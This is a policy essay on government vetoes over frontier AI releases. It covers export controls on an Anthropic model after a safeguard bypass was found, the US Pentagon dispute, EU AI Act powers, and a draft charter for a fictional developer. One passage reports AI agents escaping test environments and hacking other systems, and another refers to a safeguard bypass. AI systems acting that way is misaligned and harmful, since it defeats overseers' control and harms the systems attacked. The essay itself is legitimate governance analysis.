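Anthropic took the models offline within hours, but Fable had already been public for three days. If Anthropic had published the model's weights on 9 June, the letter would have come too late. It might also have had a weaker legal basis, because the export regulations exempt software that is already widely available. A consent right would have worked better, because Anthropic would have needed permission before publishing anything.

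A consent right might not have prevented the problem, though. According to Anthropic, the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. An official with a veto might well have read the results, approved the release, and learned about Amazon's technique afterwards. The right would then have been useless unless it also let the government withdraw its consent.

The government improvised both its legal theory and its source of information. Amazon, which has its own AI business, happened to find the flaw and knew which officials to call. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter because the rules did not require it.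 The decision therefore rested with Commerce, and Anthropic had no published standard for how serious a bypass had to be to trigger an order.

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the United States lacks proportionate remedies for such problems. For example, the government might have given Anthropic a week to block Amazon's technique while Fable stayed online. But a milder remedy would have required officials and the company to agree on how dangerous the technique was.

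### What is voluntary about government previews

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which offered developers a cooperative way to involve the government. The order required officials to design classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use these tests to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models".

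Under the order, a developer may ask whether a model it is building is covered. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before offering it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. These steps are voluntary, and the order does not require the developer to wait for the results or follow the government's advice. It states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing of new models. Just Security points out that Trump could not lawfully have created a licensing system without authority from Congress.

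The events of June made the offer harder to refuse. On 26 June, after a government request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI said this should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE (2026). It released the models generally on 9 July. Kessler told the House committee that developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's procedure.

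The White House finished the framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. The Next Web reported that the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

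The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". That fairly describes the pressure on developers but not the law, because a licensing authority can refuse permission, while under the framework the government can only ask for a preview and must fall back on export controls if a developer says no. No developer is known to have refused. Companies also have a reason to take part, since the government may be less likely to suddenly restrict a model it has already examined.

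### When the government wants fewer limits

The June order restricted an Anthropic model because officials thought its safeguards were too weak, although the Pentagon had punished Anthropic earlier in the year for limits it considered too strict.

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using it for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put the words "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused. It wanted assurances on both subjects, and the government rejected any restrictions, according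 to Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

Trump and Hegseth responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. They also ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

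Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts:

- In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in August. She wrote that the government's record was "slim". The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), reports that she found the designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.
- In Washington, a federal appeals court ruled for the government on 25 September by two votes to one. The case concerned a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a security risk.

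According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals court accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was part of the risk. An army could reasonably worry about depending on software that its supplier might alter during a war. But a developer needs the same ability to add safeguards to a dangerous model or withdraw it, so the ruling could make developers that sell to the government less willing to keep that ability.

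On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had still not decided on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would rehear the case.

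The dispute makes the government's motives in June harder to judge. Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. But the warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors, the controls lasted less than three weeks, and officials soon asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Genuine concern about cyberattacks was probably one motive, but officials might have phoned a company on better terms with the administration instead of giving it a 90-minute deadline.

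Anthropic could refuse Hegseth's demand because he was a customer, though it lost the government's business by refusing. If the government had held a golden share as broad as the British government's 2010 share in QinetiQ, Hegseth could have ordered Anthropic's board to drop both limits. A right only to block releases would be safer, but a government could still refuse to approve a new model until the company removed a limit the government disliked.

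### The EU's power over market access

The European Union has a clearer legal basis for stopping a release. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It can demand documents, test a model and bring in independent experts. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* contrasts these published powers with the classified threshold in Trump's order.

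If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce it. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission does not appear to have restricted any model by early December 2026. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after AI agents from both companies escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. A formal investigation would still be several steps away from an order to withdraw a model.

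The Act would also be difficult to use in an emergency. Just Security notes that the Act requires developers to reduce serious risks without specifying by how much, so a company could argue that its safeguards were adequate. The Act also exempts much research and testing before a model reaches the market, which limits its use against internal deployment. The Commission could not recall model weights once they were published.

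### What a golden share would add

In the United States, a consent right would fill a gap. The preview framework lets officials see a model early but gives them no right to stop it. Export controls can stop some access, but their legal basis is uncertain, and in Fable's case they were used only after the release. A consent right in a developer's charter could give officials both early information and the power to refuse, and no court would have to decide whether answering a prompt is an export. It could also cover American users and, if written into the charter, internal deployment.

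The government could use export controls to obtain such a right, much as it used investment screening at U.S. Steel. Lutnick could have demanded one before lifting the controls on Fable, but he does not appear to have asked. A right obtained under that much pressure would be easier to challenge than one a developer accepted in return for land or money.

A consent right would still bind only one company. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". If Congress passed a law that applied to every developer, with the criteria and appeals that the June order lacked, a golden share would mainly be useful for whatever the law left out.

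Any such law might well leave out internal deployment. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, suggested to Axios that officials should assess the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter, because checks just before a launch come under pressure to finish quickly. A charter could require those assessments without an act of Congress.

A golden share would add less in the EU, where the Commission can already keep a model off the market. It would be most useful for internal deployment and for published weights, where the AI Act is weakest. But a European government could realistically obtain one only in a domestic developer, while the Act also covers American companies that offer their models in Europe.

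Many other countries have neither a leading AI developer nor a market large enough to give them leverage over one. Their citizens lost access to Fable in June because of a decision in Washington, and they had no say in its return. Such a country could not obtain a golden share in Anthropic, but it might be able to attach conditions to land or power for a data centre, such as early access to test results for models that run there. The developer could move the models elsewhere if the terms became too demanding.

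## What an AI release veto would need to contain

Larkfield, the fictional developer that received land and cheap power, accepted a charter with obvious gaps. The company could use any model internally, its own staff ran the tests, and the minister had no deadline for deciding and no standard for refusing consent. Suppose Larkfield is a Delaware company, so its charter may contain consent rights, and the US government negotiates a better charter.

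Two leading developers published proposals in June 2026 that supply some of the wording, though they disagree on whether governments should be able to block a release. In its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), Anthropic wants governments to have some way "to block or deter deployment" of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require government evaluation before the most capable models are released, but would leave the release decision to the developer. Both companies were proposing general laws, whereas a charter binds only Larkfield.

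### Which systems and which uses

> 1. Larkfield shall not release a covered system, or use one internally except for isolated testing, without the Reviewer's written consent. This clause also binds every company that Larkfield controls and anyone who trains or runs models on its behalf.
>
> 2. A system is covered if it is materially more capable than every system the Reviewer has cleared, or has materially weaker safeguards.

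Many proposed laws instead cover any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, explain why this works badly. A California bill set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1-mini, which almost certainly fell below the threshold but beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. Developers could also dispute whether to count failed training runs or the computation used to generate training data, and could keep a model just under the threshold.

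Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large companies instead, for example those that spend above a certain amount on AI research. A charter already applies to a single company, so Clause 2 only has to pick out that company's riskiest systems. It adapts a comparison that Anthropic proposed for deciding when developers must publish safety information.

Larkfield could try to avoid clause 2 by releasing ten small upgrades, each only slightly better than the last. The clause therefore compares a new system with those the Reviewer has cleared, not with the previous release. Larkfield could also make a cleared model more capable by connecting it to new tools or giving it more computing time per task, so the clause covers whole systems rather than weights alone. But Larkfield's engineers would be the first to judge whether a system is "materially" more capable, and they would have a reason to decide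 that it isn't.

### Quarterly assessments

> 3. Every quarter, the Reviewer shall assess Larkfield's most capable systems, whether or not Larkfield plans to release them. The Reviewer shall state whether Larkfield may use each one internally, offer it as a service or publish its weights.

Helen Toner suggested regular assessments instead of checks at release, and this clause puts that suggestion into the charter. Assessments on fixed dates don't delay a launch the company has already planned. They also cover unreleased models, which Toner told Axios could leak to adversaries or be misused inside the company.

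OpenAI's proposal also includes periodic assessments of "highly capable internal deployments", but the assessors would only report what they found. Anthropic would have developers publish a risk report every six months, covering internal models that are substantially riskier than the ones they offer to customers.

Even with quarterly assessments, a model could appear and reach the public between two of them. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after first using it internally. Under clause 1, Larkfield would have to wait for the next assessment or request an early one. Early assessments would bring back some of the time pressure that Toner wants to avoid, since Larkfield would mostly request them when it was in a hurry.

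Larkfield could easily use the testing exception to avoid the clause, for example by letting a new model write the company's software for months and calling this a test. The charter should therefore define isolated testing narrowly, so that the model has no access to the internet, the company's code or its training runs. Larkfield might also finish its strongest model the day after an assessment, so the Reviewer would need to see the company's training schedule.

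### Notice and test results

> 4. Larkfield shall notify the Reviewer within two business days of having reason to believe that a new system is covered. It shall provide all test results and access to the most capable versions, with and without safeguards. Its chief executive shall certify that the results are complete.

Larkfield could satisfy a looser clause by testing a weak version. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* notes that companies sometimes have specialised internal versions that they don't seem to test. When it was written, only OpenAI had committed to testing versions built for particular tasks, and there was limited evidence that it had done so. A version trained for biology could be much more dangerous than the general model Larkfield shows officials.

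Clause 4 requires Larkfield to give the results to the Reviewer but does not require it to publish them. A commentary by the Institute for Law & AI explains that laws making companies publish information about their AI systems can face challenges under the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech. Confidential disclosure is probably safer legally, but *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that closed-door testing by a few organisations leaves the public unable to prepare for new capabilities, such as highly realistic fake images. The Reviewer could reduce this problem by publishing its own decisions and reasons.

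### Deadline, decision-maker and standard

> 5. After giving notice, Larkfield shall wait 21 days. The Reviewer has three business days to identify anything missing from the notice. The Reviewer may extend the wait once, by 14 days. If the Reviewer does not answer in time, Larkfield may use the system internally or offer it as a service, but may not publish its weights.

The 21 days come from the Belgian scheme that the European Court upheld. With the extension, Larkfield would wait at most 35 days after a complete notice, which is a little less than Mythos Preview's six weeks.

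OpenAI's proposal would let a developer release a model without penalty whenever the government missed its deadline. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the proposal, objects that the rule would be weakest when the agency was busiest. She suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. But if a missed deadline always meant refusal, an understaffed or hostile office could block a harmless model by ignoring it. Clause 5 gives a missed deadline one effect for a service and another for published weights, because Larkfield can withdraw only the service.

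Larkfield might exploit the deadline by sending dozens of notices in one week. The Reviewer might exploit it by repeatedly finding the notice incomplete, so the clause allows only three days for that objection.

> 6. The Reviewer is the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Reviewer may refuse consent only if Larkfield has withheld required information or access, or if written findings show that the system, even with its safeguards, poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm. That harm must come from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of an AI system, or automated AI research that makes one of these more likely. The Reviewer shall publish reasons, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

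The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department body that evaluates advanced models. Its director is a better choice to hold the veto than a minister, who may know little about model testing. But the director's superiors could still pressure the director or appoint someone more agreeable.

CAISI would also need more people. Khan reports that a draft House bill implied a budget of about $100 million a year, and she thinks expert staff would be harder to get than computing power. She counts roughly five leading developers. If all five accepted quarterly assessments, CAISI would have to do twenty a year and could spend about $5 million on each if it did nothing else. Many qualified assessors would come from the companies they were judging, so CAISI would need strict rules on conflicts of interest.

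The standard comes from Anthropic's list of risks. One of Anthropic's options would restrict officials further, by letting them act only when a developer had skipped or rushed a required evaluation, or when the developer's own assessment or an independent evaluator had found a significant risk. Officials could not substitute their own judgment. This would protect developers from political interference, but a developer could largely determine the result by choosing a lenient evaluator. Anthropic recognises this danger and suggests assigning evaluators at random. Clause 6 instead lets the Reviewer judge the risk directly.

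The standard would rule out some abuses, such as the Reviewer refusing consent in order to protect jobs or to make Larkfield drop a contractual limit on surveillance. Its loosest part is loss of control, because researchers have no accepted way to measure that risk. An official with another motive could cite it, and Larkfield would find it hard to prove the official wrong.

### Appeals and court orders

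> 7. If Larkfield contests a refusal, the government shall within 14 days ask a court to uphold it, and shall bear the burden of proof. The refusal lapses after 60 days unless the court upholds it, except that Larkfield may not publish the weights until the court has ruled.
>
> 8. A court may forbid a threatened breach and order Larkfield to withdraw a system. The Reviewer may withdraw consent on the grounds in clause 6. Repaying public money does not release Larkfield from any clause.

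The right to withdraw consent is for flaws that emerge after approval, like the one that Amazon's researchers found in Fable.

Larkfield's managers could still publish the weights overnight, before anyone reached a judge. A body inside the company with the power to halt a release, like OpenAI's safety committee, could act faster than a court. Neither could stop an employee from secretly copying the weights and posting them online.

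### A separate clause for changes of control

> 9. Larkfield needs the Commerce Department's written consent before:
>
> - anyone acquires 25% of its votes, alone or with others, or the right to choose most of its directors;
> - it sells, pledges or transfers the weights of a covered system, or most of its computing capacity;
> - it licenses those weights, or the methods used to train them, to another company;
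> - it makes any agreement under which one buyer will hire more than a fifth of its research staff within a year.
>
> The department may refuse only on national security grounds, or because the buyer will not accept clauses 1 to 8.

CAISI's director would have no particular skill in judging buyers, so another part of the department should decide whether to block a sale of the company. That office could take longer to decide, because a sale rarely has to happen within weeks.

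The last two items cover a buyer that wants Larkfield's technology without buying the company. Suppose a rival pays $3 billion for a licence to Larkfield's training methods and hires 70 of its 100 leading researchers. Nobody has bought any shares, and the shareholders may never vote. Larkfield's charter is intact, but the people who can build dangerous models now work for a company that never agreed to the veto.

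Clause 9 would cover that agreement. It would not apply if the rival hired the researchers away with better pay, because Larkfield would not have agreed to anything. In California, at least, Larkfield could not prevent this by forbidding its staff to leave for a competitor, because the state generally refuses to enforce such terms.

Buyers could also avoid the 25% limit by acquiring 24% each and voting together, or by buying debt that later converts into shares. The words "alone or with others" cover the first method, and the charter should count convertible debt as shares to cover the second. As in the British articles, the board could disregard votes above the limit. If Larkfield had a parent company, the government would need the same clause in the parent's charter.

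### Why a clawback is too weak

Clause 8 does not rely on recovering a subsidy because a rich company may find it cheaper to break the condition. A developer that cares only about money gains from a breach when

expected extra profit > chance of detection × repayment.

The extra profit is the profit from breaking the rule minus the profit from obeying it. If the Reviewer would have approved a model two months later, Larkfield gains only from the two-month head start. The government also has to demand the money once it detects a violation, and Commerce gave up many of its rights against Intel without making such a demand.

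Suppose Larkfield has received $10 billion. The profits and probabilities in this table are invented:

| Breach | Extra profit | Chance of repayment | Expected repayment | Does the breach pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launching a modest upgrade early | $6 billion | 95% | $9.5 billion | No |
| Secretly using a model internally | $4 billion | 25% | $2.5 billion | Yes |
| Launching a major new model | $30 billion | 100% | $10 billion | Yes |

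A public release is easy to detect, so the clawback fails to deter one only when the model is very valuable. It may fail to deter internal deployment even when the gain is modest, because that is easy to hide. To deter the secret use in the table, the government would need to demand more than $16 billion, over one and a half times the subsidy. A contract could set a penalty that large, but a court might refuse to enforce it if it bore no relation to the harm.

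Even a $10 billion repayment would be small compared with the value of a leading developer. If Larkfield were worth $1.75 trillion, about as much as Anthropic at its stock market listing in November 2026, the repayment would be less than 0.6% of its value. If breaking the condition raised that value by 1%, shareholders would gain $17.5 billion, which is more than the company would have to repay. Managers might still obey for fear of lawsuits or of losing customers and staff, but the repayment itself would give them little reason to.

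For open weights, the size of the repayment matters only as a deterrent before release. If the threat fails to deter Larkfield, the government gets its money back, but everyone who downloaded the model still has a copy. A court order can prevent this harm only if the judge signs it before the weights are published.

### Sold, subsidised or imposed

American courts would treat Larkfield's clauses differently depending on how the government obtained them. Larkfield might sell the government a golden share at a negotiated price, with no other benefit at stake, or grant one in return for a subsidy. The government might also require Larkfield to issue one.

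#### Authority from Congress

An imposed veto would almost certainly need a new statute. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point to the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides matters of great economic or political importance. They think no existing agency has such authority over model releases. The Defense Production Act lets a president secure supplies for national defence, but Congress did not write it to keep a product off the market.

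A new statute could be slow to apply. Mark and Scher estimate that the White House can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule and another 90 to review the final one, with 30 to 60 days for public comment in between. That is up to 240 days, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments. Congress could shorten the process, and rules about grants and contracts are exempt from the comment stage.

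The government would also need legal authority to buy a share or attach it to a subsidy, but Larkfield's agreement would weaken the major questions argument. The argument would regain strength if officials obtained the same veto from every leading developer, because the contracts would work like a licensing system that Congress never approved.

It may also be hard to tell whether Larkfield agreed freely. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) argued that Trump's promise not to require permission for new models means little if models that skip the voluntary process can suddenly face severe restrictions. A developer that sold a share to avoid such restrictions could later say it had no real choice.

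#### Conditions on public money

The rule against trading a benefit for a constitutional right also limits subsidies. The U.S. Supreme Court applied it in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had funded groups fighting HIV/AIDS abroad, but only if they adopted a policy opposing prostitution. The groups wanted to stay neutral, partly because the policy could make it harder to work with prostitutes.

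The Court struck the condition down. It distinguished terms that specify what the government is paying for from terms that "leverage funding to regulate speech outside the contours of the program itself", though it admitted that the line was "hardly clear". Congress could forbid the groups to spend federal money promoting prostitution, but it could not dictate their beliefs.

If releasing a model counts as speech, then under this ruling a veto limited to models trained in the subsidised data centre would be easier to defend than a broader one, because the government can say it is defining what it pays for. But Larkfield could avoid that veto by training its most dangerous model elsewhere. Clause 1 is much harder to evade because it covers every model Larkfield builds, including those it pays for itself, but that breadth also makes it much more vulnerable in court.

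#### Is a model speech?

The Supreme Court has not decided whether the First Amendment protects an AI model's output. Developers rely heavily on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media. According to the Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media*, the ruling recognised that the amendment can protect a platform's editorial judgments about what to host and how to present it. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, extends this to developers' choices of training data and safeguards, and adds that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source. Reid (2026), in *Moody v. Netchoice and Telecom Law's First Amendment*, is more cautious, noting that the ruling "raised more questions than it answered".

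Later cases have not settled the matter:

- A family sued Character Technologies after a 14-year-old who had spent months talking to its chatbot took his own life. Judge Anne Conway let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech but was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech, according to *The Listener's First Amendment*. The case later settled, as Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, reports.
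- Elon Musk's company xAI challenged a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, arguing that developing a model is an "expressive act" (JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*). In April 2026 a judge paused enforcement until the court could rule on xAI's request to block the law. Colorado had joined the request for a pause, so this was not a ruling on free speech.
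- Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes another dispute, over ChatGPT's alleged help to a gunman in Florida, which was still before a federal court in October 2026.

Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but probably not weights, which are machine instructions that no human can read. On that view, a veto over releasing open weights might raise fewer free speech problems than a veto over a chatbot. The distinction is sensible but open to challenge, since people publish weights so they can be used to run a system that produces text.

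If courts did treat a release as speech, clause 1 would be a prior restraint, a government restriction that stops speech before it happens. Courts are very suspicious of prior restraints but sometimes allow licensing systems with clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court and a burden of proof on the government. Clauses 5 to 7 provide all four, at least for services. The ban on publishing weights while a case continues is more vulnerable to legal challenge because it has no time limit.

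The clauses might also have to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling public interest and a rule no broader than necessary. Paradis (2024) thinks this is the right test in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. Mark and Scher hope for a milder test, but accept that checking whether a model gives instructions for a biological weapon involves judging the content of its answers. They think the government could still win. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government ban training for designated terrorist groups without proving that an attack was imminent. That precedent fits biological weapons better than loss of control, which a judge may find speculative.

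A court order blocking a release can quickly lose its effect if someone else publishes similar material. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing what it called the secret of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

Selling the share voluntarily could weaken Larkfield's own free speech claim, much as people can agree by contract to keep secrets. But its users, who did not sign the agreement, might argue that the government was blocking speech they wanted to receive. It is unclear whether a court would consider that argument when a private company had agreed not to offer the speech.

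#### Taking property

The Constitution also requires the government to pay when it takes private property. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), raisin growers challenged a rule that made them set aside part of their crop for the government, without payment, to support prices. The share was 47% in one year and 30% in the next. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the growers. It held, among other things, that the government cannot make growers give up raisins without compensation as a condition of selling the rest, according to SCOTUSblog's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*.

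If Larkfield sold its golden share for a fair price, it would have little ground to object. A subsidy would probably count as payment too. A law that made Larkfield issue the share for nothing before it could sell AI services would look more like the raisin rule in *Horne*. The government could answer that selling a dangerous model is more like selling pesticides than selling raisins. The Court had earlier let regulators require pesticide makers to disclose trade secrets in return for a permit, and *Horne* distinguished that case instead of overruling it. This is a good argument for making Larkfield hand over its test results, but a weaker one for taking a share.

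*Horne* also left the government free to regulate sales reasonably. If the government imposed a veto, it would therefore find an ordinary law on dangerous releases easier to defend than a requirement that Larkfield give it a share for free.
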